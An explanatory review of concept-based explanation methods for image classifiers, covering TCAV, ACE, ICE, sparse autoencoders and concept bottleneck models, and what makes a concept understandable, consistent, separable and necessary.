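# What makes a good concept for explaining a vision model: understandability, consistency, separability and necessity

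## What a visual concept is and how a network represents it

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning models understandable to people. Its methods describe which visual ideas an image model relied on, such as stripes, a wheel or a logo, rather than which pixels. Researchers call these ideas concepts. A concept is useful in an explanation only if people can recognise it, its examples resemble one another and differ from those of other concepts, and the model's prediction depends on it. Establishing whether a concept meets these conditions is difficult, partly because the field has no agreed definition of "concept" and partly because a concept can take half a dozen forms inside a network.

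### Classifiers, activations and feature space

An image classifier uses the pixels of a picture to compute a score for each class on a fixed list, then predicts the class with the highest score. ImageNet, a photo collection used in much of this research, has 1,000 classes, including "police van". *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) examined how Inception-V3, a widely used classifier, handles that class. The van's wheels and police logo mattered for the prediction, but the asphalt under it did not, even though asphalt appears in almost every photo.

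The network turns pixels into scores through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list, and these numbers are the picture's activations at that layer. A layer with *m* units (also called neurons) produces *m* numbers, so each picture can be treated as a point in an *m*-dimensional space, called the layer's feature space, "latent space" or "activation space". Pictures that the layer represents similarly lie near one another in this space. For the mathematics, we can split the network in two at a chosen layer *l*, as *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) does. The function $f_l$ turns the picture $x$ into activations $f_l(x)$, and $h_{l,k}$ turns those activations into the score for class *k*.

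Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. A layer produces a grid with one list of numbers for each position in the picture. Kim and colleagues join the whole grid into one long vector. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, treat each position as a separate point, so that a concept can be present in one corner of a picture and absent from another. Ghorbani and colleagues cut the picture into segments and run each segment through the network separately.

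How well a network represents a concept also depends on the layer. Kim and colleagues tested how accurately a simple classifier could detect different concepts from the activations of successive layers. It detected colours well throughout the network, but its accuracy on objects and people rose towards the later layers. An early layer may therefore capture little of a concept like "police logo" beyond its colours and edges.

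### Why maps of important pixels are not enough

The older way to explain a classifier's decision is a saliency map, or heat map, which is a copy of the picture in which the brightest pixels are those that mattered most to the score. One simple method computes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. Suppose the map for a police van highlights a patch of the side door that contains the logo, some lettering, white paint and the edge of a window. The map could look the same whichever of these had raised the score. Similarly, in an example from Puścian (2026), a map that highlights a mouth cannot separate the shape of the smile from the whiteness of the teeth. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a gap between where a model "looks" and what it "sees". A heat map also covers only one picture,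 so readers have to compare many maps and guess what the bright patches have in common, which makes it easy to find what they already expected.

Kim and colleagues tested how well people read such maps. They trained networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed at the bottom, and varied how often the word was wrong. They then ran each network on photos without captions to tell whether it had relied on the picture or the word. Fifty people saw saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and people were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The task was artificial and used only two kinds of map, so the result doesn't show that all heat maps are uninformative. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) found that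 heat maps were enough for real users to expose biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones.

### Definitions of "concept"

Ghorbani and colleagues wrote that a precise definition of a concept "is not easy" and listed desirable properties instead. Others have defined the word, but their definitions disagree. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, quote a definition from a survey of the field, on which concepts are human-interpretable features of the input "that are important for the model's decision-making process". They adopt a different definition, which they call the most common, that a concept is a notion natural language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". The glossary in the published version of the survey, *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025),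 doesn't require importance either. It defines a concept as a "high-level, human-understandable abstraction" that captures key features or patterns in data. Grobrügge and colleagues require that the model has learned the pattern and that people can tie it to a visual attribute. Vielhaben and colleagues formally define a concept by its geometry in feature space, without reference to people.

The asphalt under the police van has a name and people recognise it, so it is a concept under the language-based definition. Under the definition that requires importance, it is not a concept for this class. A pattern that drives the prediction but has no name is a concept only under the second definition. For testing concepts, the practical choice is to use the word "concept" for any visual idea that serves as a unit of explanation, together with whatever represents it in the network, and to treat importance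 as something to measure. Otherwise "asphalt is an unimportant concept" would be a contradiction.

### The forms a concept takes in a network

Ghorbani and colleagues represent a concept by a cluster of image segments. Their "wheel" concept, for example, is a set of segments cut from many photos of police vans and grouped because their activations lie close together in feature space. This representation is appealing because a person can look at the segments directly.

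The simplest form a concept can take inside the network is a single neuron. Network Dissection, a 2017 method that Poeta and colleagues describe, compares the area of a picture where a neuron responds with areas that people have labelled, and gives the neuron the label with the largest overlap. A wheel neuron would respond to wheels and little else. Neurons are often less selective than that. Experiments with a later method, Net2Vec, showed that weighted combinations of filters identify a concept better than one filter does, and that a single filter can help represent several concepts.

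A weighted combination of neurons is a direction in feature space, an arrow with one coordinate per neuron. Vielhaben and colleagues arrange the possibilities from narrow to general. A single neuron is an arrow along one axis. Next come arrows at right angles to one another, and then arrows at any angle, which is sensible because nothing in a network forces its representations of a wheel and a window to be perpendicular. Their own proposal is more general still. A concept is a linear subspace, which several directions span together:

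$$C = \mathrm{span}(c_1, \dots, c_d)$$

"Wheel" might then occupy a plane, which allows more variation than a single line. With subspaces, each activation vector in the last layer before the class scores also splits in only one way into a part for each concept plus a remainder. The contributions of these parts add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Vielhaben and colleagues report that they need far fewer subspaces than single directions to account for the same share of the prediction. Grobrügge and colleagues, who build on the method, object that its explanations can be hard for people to understand.

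All these forms suit a network that is already trained. A concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in from the start. One of its layers has a unit for each concept on a list ("wheel", "police logo" and so on), people label the training pictures with these concepts, and the rest of the network computes the class from those units. The labels don't fully determine what each unit means, however. Lee and colleagues note that the units can "leak", meaning that together they may come to encode further information that raises accuracy but isn't in any of the labels.

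### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

The best-known way to find a direction for a concept comes from Kim and colleagues. Their method uses a set of pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. The network processes both sets up to layer *l*, and a linear classifier is trained to separate the two groups of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_C$, is perpendicular to that boundary and points toward the concept examples.

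The CAV makes it possible to ask whether stripes push a picture towards the class "zebra". One nudges the picture's activations a tiny step along the CAV and sees whether the zebra score goes up. In symbols, the sensitivity of class *k* to concept *C* for picture *x* is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C$$

where the gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast the class score changes with each activation. In a toy layer with two units, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) give 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. The result is positive, so the nudge raises the score. The TCAV score (the T stands for "testing with") is the share of the class's pictures for which this happens:

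$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{n_k^{+}}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of pictures of class *k*, and $n_k^{+}$ is the number of those pictures whose sensitivity to the concept is above zero. If a small step towards the stripes concept raises the zebra score for 72 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.72. Only the sign of each sensitivity counts, so a picture whose zebra score barely rises counts as much as one whose score rises a lot. A TCAV score of 0.72 therefore doesn't mean that stripes make up 72% of the decision. It also doesn't measure the effect of removing the stripes, which would take a different experiment.

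Training on a random set of photos also produces a CAV, and this meaningless CAV can get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one network, this check rejected "dotted", which had scored high for zebras in one of the layers. The check cannot guarantee that the direction means what the user intended, because a CAV picks up whatever sets the examples apart from random photos. When Kim and colleagues used a CAV made from pictures of chief executives to sort pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the example pictures.

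Using a flat boundary also assumes that a plane can separate a concept's examples from the rest. Some concepts may form a clump in feature space that no plane separates cleanly. A later method, Concept Activation Regions, allows a curved boundary and represents the concept as a region.

### Sparse autoencoders and polysemantic neurons

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network that is already trained. It rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that turns the activations $x$, a list of *D* numbers, into a longer list $z = \sigma(W_{enc}^{\top}(x - b))$, and a decoder that rebuilds the activations as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}^{\top} z + b$.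 The matrices $W$ and the offset $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ sets many of the entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one dictionary item, and each item is a direction in feature space. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many items at once; some versions instead keep only the *K* largest entries. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), the dictionary has from twice to over a hundred times as many items as the layer has dimensions. The activations for a police van might come out as 0.9 × "wheel" plus 0.6 × "police logo" plus 0.2 × "asphalt", with thousands of other items at zero.

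The dictionary is so large because many ordinary neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated concepts. If a neuron responds to both wheels and human faces, its activation alone does not reveal which of them is in the picture. A unit that responds to only one concept is monosemantic. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than a layer has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out the hope that, if this explanation is right and only a few concepts are present at a time, a dictionary with more items than the layer has dimensions can give each concept its own item and still describe each picture with only a few items.

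The items may not match human concepts. Klotz and colleagues describe how "striped belly", a feature of some birds, may be split between an item for stripes and an item for the belly region. Concepts that occur together can also merge into one item. If two features always occur together in the data, no method that only tries to rebuild the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if every police van in the collection had both a logo and a light bar, and nothing else had either, an SAE could store the two as one item and rebuild the activations just as well.

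SAEs resemble the earlier forms more than their vocabulary suggests. Fel treats all concept extraction as dictionary learning, which means finding a set of items from which one can rebuild the activations. Clustering is the extreme case in which each segment uses exactly one item. The methods still produce different concepts in practice. *ConceptScope* (2025) contrasts concepts from Grobrügge and colleagues' segment-based method, such as "airplane tail" and "sky", with SAE items as fine as "military aircraft" and "landing".

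### Concepts that people choose and concepts that algorithms find

With TCAV, Network Dissection and most bottleneck models, people choose the concepts beforehand and supply labelled examples. This makes the intended meaning clear, but the method can only test concepts that someone thought to include. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for ImageNet's basketball class was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of the 50 training photos they looked at, 48 contained a jersey. Someone listing concepts for basketball would start with the ball and might never think of jerseys. Language models now write such lists too. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) points out that people and language models usually compile these lists without regard to the training data or the network, so a list may include concepts that the network can hardly distinguish.

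Automatic concept discovery starts from the model and a set of pictures, without anyone naming or labelling concepts first. *FastCAV* (2025) reran Ghorbani and colleagues' method on the police van class and found 24 relevant concepts with one way of computing CAVs and 22 with another. Each discovered concept is a group of image patches or a numbered dictionary item that someone still has to name. A person can name two dozen clusters, but for an SAE with more than 100,000 items, researchers usually give a language model the pictures that activate an item and ask it what they have in common.

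Some discovered concepts are hard to name, and sometimes several seem to deserve the same name. Ghorbani and colleagues' method returned three separate concepts for the surface of the ocean (wavy, calm and shiny), all with similarly high TCAV scores. They left open whether the network represents the three differently or the method had split one concept into three.

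## The four requirements as researchers have stated them

Ghorbani and colleagues listed three properties that a concept-based explanation should have: meaningfulness, coherency and importance. They called the list "a good starting point" and did not claim that it was complete.

### Meaningfulness, coherency and importance

They call a concept meaningful if an example of it means something on its own. A single pixel doesn't meet this condition, but a patch of the image that shows a texture or part of an object can. They add that different people should attach similar meanings to the concept. Both conditions concern understandability.

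Coherency also has two parts, since examples of a concept should be "perceptually similar" to each other and should differ from examples of other concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues treat this as one property, but a concept can have either part without the other. If a method returns two groups of segments that both contain only wheels, each group is consistent but the two are not separable. If one group mixes wheels with faces, and no other group contains either, that group is separable from the rest but inconsistent. Splitting coherency into consistency within a concept and separability between concepts gives four requirements instead of three.

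A concept counts as important for a class when its presence is "necessary for the true prediction" of the class's pictures, meaning that the model would no longer recognise the class without it. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example that the object the model has to recognise is necessary and the background colour is not. This example does not distinguish what makes a picture belong to a class from what the model relies on. For the classifier they studied, the most important concept for basketball was the players' jerseys, so an explanation of that classifier has to report them, even though anyone would call the ball necessary to basketball.

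### Rosch on categories

Psychologists held that members of a category should be similar to each other and different from members of other categories long before anyone asked for both in a neural network. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) wrote that to categorise a thing is to treat it as equivalent to the other members of its category and as different from everything outside it. A fine category such as "kitchen chair" lets people predict many things about an object, while a coarser one saves effort by letting them ignore irrelevant differences.

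Rosch and colleagues expressed the balance through cue validity. The validity of an attribute $x$ as a cue to a category $y$ is $P(y \mid x)$, the probability that a thing with the attribute belongs to the category. It rises when the attribute is common inside the category and falls when it is common elsewhere. A category's total cue validity is the sum of the validities of all its attributes. The total is low for a broad category such as furniture, because its members share few attributes, and for a narrow one such as kitchen chair, because it shares most of its attributes with other kinds of chair. "Chair" lies between them and has the highest total, which makes it what Rosch and colleagues call a basic-level category.

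To test the idea, they gave 200 students the names of objects at three levels of generality and 75 seconds per name to list attributes. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted only if at least six of them listed it. Rosch reports in *Principles of Categorization*, a 1978 chapter, that the students listed very few attributes for the broad categories and significantly more for the middle ones, but that the narrow ones brought no significant further increase. Plants and animals were an exception. The researchers had expected "oak" or "maple" to be the basic level, but for these students it was "tree", which Rosch attributes to their limited knowledge of trees.

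A single "ocean surface" concept would have more varied examples than the separate concepts "wavy", "calm" and "shiny", which overlap more with their neighbours. Consistency therefore favours finer concepts while separability favours coarser ones, so asking for both means looking for something like a basic level. Rosch and Mervis argued in 1975 that the two should coincide for natural categories of concrete objects, because people form categories around attributes that really do occur together. That reasoning doesn't establish the same for clusters that an algorithm finds in feature space. Rosch also insists that the relevant attributes are those a particular perceiver can pick up, and notes that a dog's world must include attributes of smell that ours lacks. An image classifier may likewise sort pictures by attributes that people hardly notice.

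Ghorbani and colleagues cite Rosch's chapter to support the general point that people reason with concepts more abstract than raw input features. They do not cite it for coherency, so the parallel does not prove direct influence.

### Other lists of requirements

Bouchacourt and Denoyer (2019), in *EDUCE*, stated the two parts of coherency as separate requirements, consistency and separability. EDUCE is mainly a text classifier. For each concept, it picks out a short excerpt, decides whether the excerpt shows that the concept is present, and then predicts the text's class from the list of present and absent concepts. Consistency means that the excerpts for one concept share a meaning, and separability means that they can be told apart from excerpts for other concepts. Bouchacourt and Denoyer enforce both with a second classifier that must identify the concept from the excerpt alone.

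On DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, a fresh classifier trained afterwards matched 82.4% of excerpts to the right concept, compared with 25.9% when EDUCE had trained without the extra device. Class-prediction accuracy was only 0.4 percentage points lower with the device. But one of the ten concepts for DBpedia includes the excerpts "is a genus of crane fly", "is a red portuguese wine grape" and "is the debut studio record", which begin with similar grammar but have little meaning in common. A classifier can recognise such a group easily, so a high score on this test does not show that the examples belong together in a way a reader would understand.

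For images, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, ask for "individual consistency" and "mutual distinctiveness". Their model discovers its concepts while it learns to classify, and two terms in the training objective correspond to the two requirements:

$$l_{con} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\kappa}\sum_{v_\kappa,\,v'_\kappa}\frac{\mathrm{sim}(v_\kappa, v'_\kappa)}{|H_\kappa|\,(|H_\kappa|-1)} \qquad\qquad l_{dis} = \sum_{\kappa,\,\kappa'}\frac{\mathrm{sim}(\bar v_\kappa, \bar v_{\kappa'})}{k(k-1)}$$

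There are $k$ concepts. The vector $v_\kappa$ summarises the activations in the part of one picture where concept $\kappa$ appears, $H_\kappa$ is the set of these vectors across a batch of pictures, and $\bar v_\kappa$ is their average. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Training minimises both terms, which pulls examples of the same concept together and pushes the averages of different concepts apart. Since the second term compares only averages, two concepts can score as distinct while some of their examples overlap.

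Neither pair of requirements mentions necessity. Even though both models predict from the concepts alone, any single concept may be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues found a concept for birds' feet that was consistent and distinct, but most kinds of bird have visible feet, and switching the concept off did not change which eight pictures the model treated as most similar.

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) had earlier asked for fidelity (the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input), diversity (a few non-overlapping concepts can represent each input) and grounding (people can understand each concept immediately). In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020) ask for concepts that are semantically meaningful and "coherent", which they explain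 as "distinct from other concepts". That is only half of what Ghorbani and colleagues meant by the word. Their main addition is completeness, which is a requirement on the whole set of concepts.

The lists have multiplied since then, partly because researchers want concepts for different jobs:

- *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) requires representativity (concepts capture key features of the data), completeness and alignment with human ideas.
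- Nizan, Shrout and Tal (2025), in *Concept Retrieval*, search for pictures that share an idea with a given picture. They require relevance, consistency, variety within a concept and difference between concepts.
- *FACE* (2025) requires that users can understand an explanation and that it is faithful, meaning that the model really uses the concepts it highlights.
- Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, require accurate predictions, accurate concepts and little need for expert labelling. They also measure disentanglement, the degree to which concepts are free of unwanted information about each other.
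- Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, require necessity, sufficiency and independence.

| Source | Understandability | Within-concept consistency | Separability | Necessity | Further demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Grounding | – | Diversity (in part) | – | Fidelity, few concepts |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Meaningfulness | Coherency (in part) | Coherency (in part) | Importance | – |
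| Bouchacourt and Denoyer | – | Consistency | Separability | – | – |
| Yeh and colleagues | Semantically meaningful | Consistent nearest neighbours | Coherent | – | Completeness |
| Wang and colleagues | – | Individual consistency | Mutual distinctiveness | – | – |
| *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* | Alignment | – | – | – | Representativity, completeness |
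| Nizan and colleagues | – | Consistency | Cross-concept diversity | – | Relevance, inner-concept diversity |
| *FACE* | Semantically interpretable | – | – | Faithfulness (in part) | Low complexity |
| Debole and colleagues | Concept accuracy | – | Disentanglement (in part) | – | Task accuracy, applicability, calibration |
| Rountree and colleagues | – | – | – | – | "Necessity" in another sense, sufficiency, independence |

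Researchers also sometimes use the same word for entirely different properties. In *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) repeat the three properties of Ghorbani and colleagues, but then define "coherency" in their own way. Their coherency is high when the concepts with the highest importance scores are also the ones whose segments are most similar, in the network's representation, to the full pictures they came from. A method could score well on this measure with concepts whose examples look nothing like each other.

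### What counts as understandable

People may recognise a pattern, such as the markings of a particular fish, without having a word for it. They may also choose different words for the same pattern, as when one person calls a group of segments "wheel" and another calls it "motorbike". Ghorbani and colleagues' wording covers recognition and agreement but, unlike the language-based definition, does not require a name.

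For Debole and colleagues, understandability requires that people and the model agree about which pictures contain a concept, which is a stricter condition than a readable label. This matters most when concepts already have names. If a model records "orange" for pictures of apples that people call red, its explanations use ordinary words that mean something else inside the model.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) shows that a readable concept label doesn't guarantee that a model's predictions depend on the label's meaning. The paper studies models that compute concept scores from a picture's features with one matrix, $W_c$, and class scores from the concept scores with another, $W_f$. With no nonlinear step in between, the calculation $W_f W_c f(x)$ reduces to a single matrix applied to the features $f(x)$, which makes the concepts redundant. Such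 models were over 85% accurate on 100 ImageNet classes even when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. Labels such as "wheel" and "police logo" would have made the explanations look sensible, but the predictions would have depended just as little on what those labels mean.

### Who judges similarity, and difference in what

Ghorbani and colleagues define coherency by perception, which suggests human perception, but their discovery method groups segments by distance in the network's own feature space. They acknowledge that things close together in that space may not look similar to people. Measuring consistency by the same distance has another weakness, because groups formed by that distance will tend to score well. *FaCT* (2025) instead compares examples using the features of a separate foundation model, a large network trained for general use, and subtracts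 the score that a random concept would get. *CFM* (2026) compares the area where a concept is active with regions that people have outlined and labelled, and calls the concept consistent if the two overlap well across many pictures. A perfectly uniform concept therefore gets no credit if nobody has labelled the thing it shows.

Consistent examples can be too similar. Forty almost identical photos of one wheel don't show whether the concept is "wheel", "chrome" or "this particular wheel". Nizan and colleagues therefore also ask for variety within a concept. Their pictures of a dog jumping for a frisbee differ in the breed, the height of the jump and the distance from the camera, which makes the shared idea easier to identify. They note that variety can conflict with consistency.

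Separability can refer to appearance, meaning or geometry. Bouchacourt and Denoyer separate text excerpts by meaning, but their version for images requires that the regions for one concept "look the same" and look unlike the others. Yeh and colleagues represent concepts as directions and penalise pairs that point in similar directions. Wavy and calm water look different, but both mean "sea". If a network stored "wavy" and "calm" in nearly perpendicular directions, they would be separable by appearance and geometry but not by meaning. Disentanglement is a different property, which a unit for "wheel" lacks if it becomes more active whenever a police logo is in view, because it then carries information about the logo, however distinct wheels and logos look.

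### Importance, sensitivity and two meanings of necessity

Ghorbani and colleagues define importance as necessity but score it with TCAV, which measures sensitivity. A concept is necessary if removing it would change the prediction, whereas its TCAV score is how often a tiny increase in the concept raises the class score. Suppose a model gives every police van in a collection a score of 5 for "police van" and 2 for "ambulance", its nearest rival, and removing the asphalt lowers the first score to 4. If small increases in asphalt always raise the "police van" score, asphalt gets the maximum TCAV score of 1.0, even though it is not necessary, because the model would still recognise every van without it. Ghorbani and colleagues also checked their ranking by removing concepts, which is much closer to their definition.

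Yeh and colleagues object that measuring sensitivity with tiny steps assumes a roughly linear relationship between concept and output, and can miss concepts that matter only in combination. Li and colleagues point out that a steering wheel may be a key concept for cars, but a score for the whole class also applies to photos in which no steering wheel is visible. The original definition of necessity "for a class" is therefore ambiguous between necessity in every picture, in most pictures, and on average.

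Necessity usually concerns the effect of removing a concept that is present in the input. Rountree and colleagues use the word differently in their training method, to mean that a concept absent from the input has no effect on the output. They test this by replacing the absent concept's representation with one that the model might have produced had the concept been present. The output should stay the same.

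The two conditions can conflict. A model might tell zebras from horses only by their stripes. Removing the stripes from a zebra changes the prediction, so stripes are necessary in the usual sense. Adding stripes to a horse also changes the prediction, which breaks the rule that Rountree and colleagues propose. Their optional "presence" condition is closer to ordinary necessity. It requires each concept that is present to contribute at least an equal share of the total effect. Their motivating example is a bird classifier that outputs "has red plumage" for every cardinal, although the crest drives the prediction. Their necessity condition could not rule this out, because the red plumage is present.

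### Demands on a set of concepts

The four requirements apply to concepts one at a time, or in pairs in the case of separability. An explanation usually offers several, and the set can be poor even when each member is good. Yeh and colleagues point out that someone could have ten concepts with high TCAV scores and still be far from understanding the predictions. Their completeness score measures how much of the model's accuracy one can recover from the concepts alone:

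$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

$A_{\text{model}}$ is the model's accuracy and $A_{\text{random}}$ is the accuracy of random guessing. To find $A_{\text{concepts}}$, one reduces each picture to scores for how strongly each concept appears in each part of it, trains a small network to turn these scores back into activations, and lets the rest of the original model make a prediction from them. If the accuracies are 81% for the model, 1% for guessing and 61% for the concepts, completeness is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Completeness is therefore a form of sufficiency. It does not require the concepts to be understandable, and Yeh and colleagues suggest that a set with high completeness but incomprehensible concepts may be a sign that the model relies on things that are hard to explain.

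Yeh and colleagues illustrate the need to look at whole sets of concepts with a model that answers yes when an odd number of concepts are present. Each concept is present or absent with equal probability, independently of the others. Every concept is necessary, since changing any one flips the answer. If even one is missing from the explanation, the rest predict the answer no better than chance, and completeness drops from 1 to 0. To divide the credit, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages how much a concept adds to completeness over every order in which the concepts could be added. Here only the last concept added increases completeness, and each of the $m$ concepts is last in $1/m$ of the orders, so each gets $1/m$.

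Redundant concepts produce the opposite pattern. Suppose that a model recognises a police van by its logo or its lettering, and either is enough. Removing only one of them doesn't change the prediction, so neither is necessary, though the model relies on the pair. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) handles such cases by defining explanations as sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a set that guarantees the prediction as long as its concepts stay unchanged. A contrastive explanation is a set whose change is enough to alter the prediction. Both must be minimal, meaning that dropping any concept would lose the property. For the van, "logo" and "lettering" are two separate abductive explanations, and the only contrastive explanation contains both. The checks take time that grows exponentially with the number of concepts. *OPTIMUS-Prime*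 (2026) also requires a minimal and sufficient set, but it treats each neuron as a concept and concedes that neurons rarely match human ideas.

Duplicates are also a fault of the set. Each of the three ocean concepts could be understandable and consistent, but if the network treats them as interchangeable, a removal test might show none of them to be necessary, because the other two would make up for the missing one.

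It is less clear how many concepts a set should contain. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want few, so that people can take in the explanation, but leave the number to the application. *FACE* favors explanations in which a few concepts account for most of the prediction. A shorter list is easier to read, but dropping a concept can never increase completeness, so there is a trade-off between readability and completeness.

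## How automatic discovery methods try to meet the requirements

Automatic discovery methods first extract candidate concepts from a network's activations, then estimate how much each one matters to the prediction. Fel finds these two steps throughout the literature. Whether the concepts are understandable, consistent and separable depends on the extraction. The importance estimates only rank the extracted concepts, so a concept that the extraction misses gets no rank, however much the classifier relies on it.

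### ACE and its clusters of segments

ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), a 2019 method from Ghorbani and colleagues, explains one class at a time. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they took 50 training photos and cut each photo three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures. This gave 145 segments per photo and about 7,250 per class.

Cutting photos into segments helps make concepts understandable. The segmentation algorithm groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It is fast and works at any resolution, but it can't identify objects, so some segments show nothing recognisable and others combine a wheel with the road. Neural networks that assign every pixel to a meaningful category would produce more sensible segments, but Ghorbani and colleagues decided against them because these networks need more computation and most can't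 segment at several resolutions.

ACE then enlarges each segment to the classifier's input size, without preserving its proportions, and fills any remaining space with grey. It runs the result through Inception-V3 and records the activations at a late layer, which gave the best compromise between matching textures and matching objects. K-means then sorts the segments into 25 clusters. It places 25 centres in feature space, then repeatedly assigns each segment to the nearest centre and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing. Grouping by distance is meant to provide consistency and separability.

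ACE then keeps only the 40 segments nearest each cluster's centre and drops rare clusters. It keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the photos, if they come from more than a quarter and number more than 50, or if they number more than 100. These sizes must refer to the clusters before the cut to 40. The remaining segments serve as concept examples for TCAV, which ranks the concepts.

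### Consistency by leaving things out

ACE keeps at most 40 segments from each of 25 clusters, or 1,000 in total, so it discards at least 86% of the segments before anyone looks at a concept. This selection produces some of the concepts' consistency. Suppose a cluster holds 300 segments, of which 200 show wheels and the rest show bumpers and kerbs. The 40 nearest the centre might all show wheels, and the concept would then look much more consistent than the full cluster.

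Ghorbani and colleagues justify discarding outlying segments by arguing that each is either meaningless or belongs to a concept too rare to form a cluster, such as the grass in a single police van photo. This is reasonable for summarizing a class, but the rule selects concepts by how often they appear, not by how much they influence the classifier. A badge visible in five of the 50 photos might supply 15 segments, one per photo at each resolution. It would fail all three conditions even if the classifier relied on the badge whenever it appeared. Grobrügge and colleagues object that ACE doesn't account for how much information it loses this way.

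Some clusters were still incoherent after the discarding, but Ghorbani and colleagues report that these were rare, got low TCAV scores or none, and never appeared among the five most important concepts of any class. This is reassuring for a reader who looks only at the top concepts, but it is weaker evidence that nothing in those clusters matters. A cluster that mixes two visual ideas gives a CAV pointing somewhere between them, and a low score for the mixture doesn't establish how important either idea is.

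The three near-duplicate ocean surfaces, which have similarly high scores, fail the separability requirement. K-means returns 25 clusters however many visual ideas a class contains, and ACE doesn't merge similar clusters afterwards. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried an algorithm that produced 30 to 70 clusters per class, which they simplified with a second round of clustering, but they got their best results from k-means without the second round.

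Vielhaben and colleagues add that ACE segments photos without reference to the classifier, so the segments may not correspond to anything the classifier distinguishes. A stretched segment on a grey background also looks unlike the photos the classifier trained on, and the activations it produces may partly reflect the padding. Enlarging every segment to the same size discards information about scale, but it also helped ACE put two car windows in the same concept although one was twice as big as the other.

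### Factorising the activations

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced both the segments and the clusters. Their method, ICE, runs whole photos through the network and takes the activations at every grid position of the last convolutional layer. It stacks them in a matrix $V$ with one row per position and one column per channel, then approximates this matrix by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF):

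$$V = SP + U, \qquad S \ge 0,\; P \ge 0$$

Each row of $P$ is a concept's direction in feature space. Each row of $S$ lists how strongly each concept is present at one position, and $U$ is the remainder, which the algorithm minimizes. In a toy layer with three channels, "wheel" might be (2, 0, 1) and "logo" (0, 3, 1). A position that scores 1 for wheel and 0.5 for logo, with no remainder, has activations (2, 1.5, 1.5).

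Because no entry is negative, ICE can only add concepts together, so it never represents a patch as a wheel minus a window. In k-means, by contrast, each row of $S$ would contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

This difference explains one kind of duplicate concept. Suppose patches showing mouths activate the same channels weakly in some photos and strongly in others. Their activations lie along one line from the origin, at different distances. K-means groups activations by distance and may put a centre at each end of the line, which yields two "mouth" concepts. NMF can cover both with one direction and different scores. NMF wouldn't necessarily merge the three ocean surfaces, since those may well lie in different directions.

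ICE's other advantage is that it makes the loss of information measurable. Multiplying $S$ by $P$ gives approximate activations, and the rest of the network can compute a prediction from them. Zhang and colleagues count how often the predicted class stays the same. In many networks, the only steps after the last convolutional layer are averaging over positions and a weighted sum, and then the class score splits exactly:

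$$\text{score} = \overline{S}PW + \overline{U}W + b$$

The bars stand for averages over positions, $W$ holds the class weights and $b$ is a constant. The product $PW$ gives each concept one weight that applies to every picture. The term $\overline{U}W$ is the part of the score that the concepts leave out. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) points out that the concept contributions and the constant add up to the score for the rebuilt activations, and that how closely this score matches the original depends on how well the activations are rebuilt.

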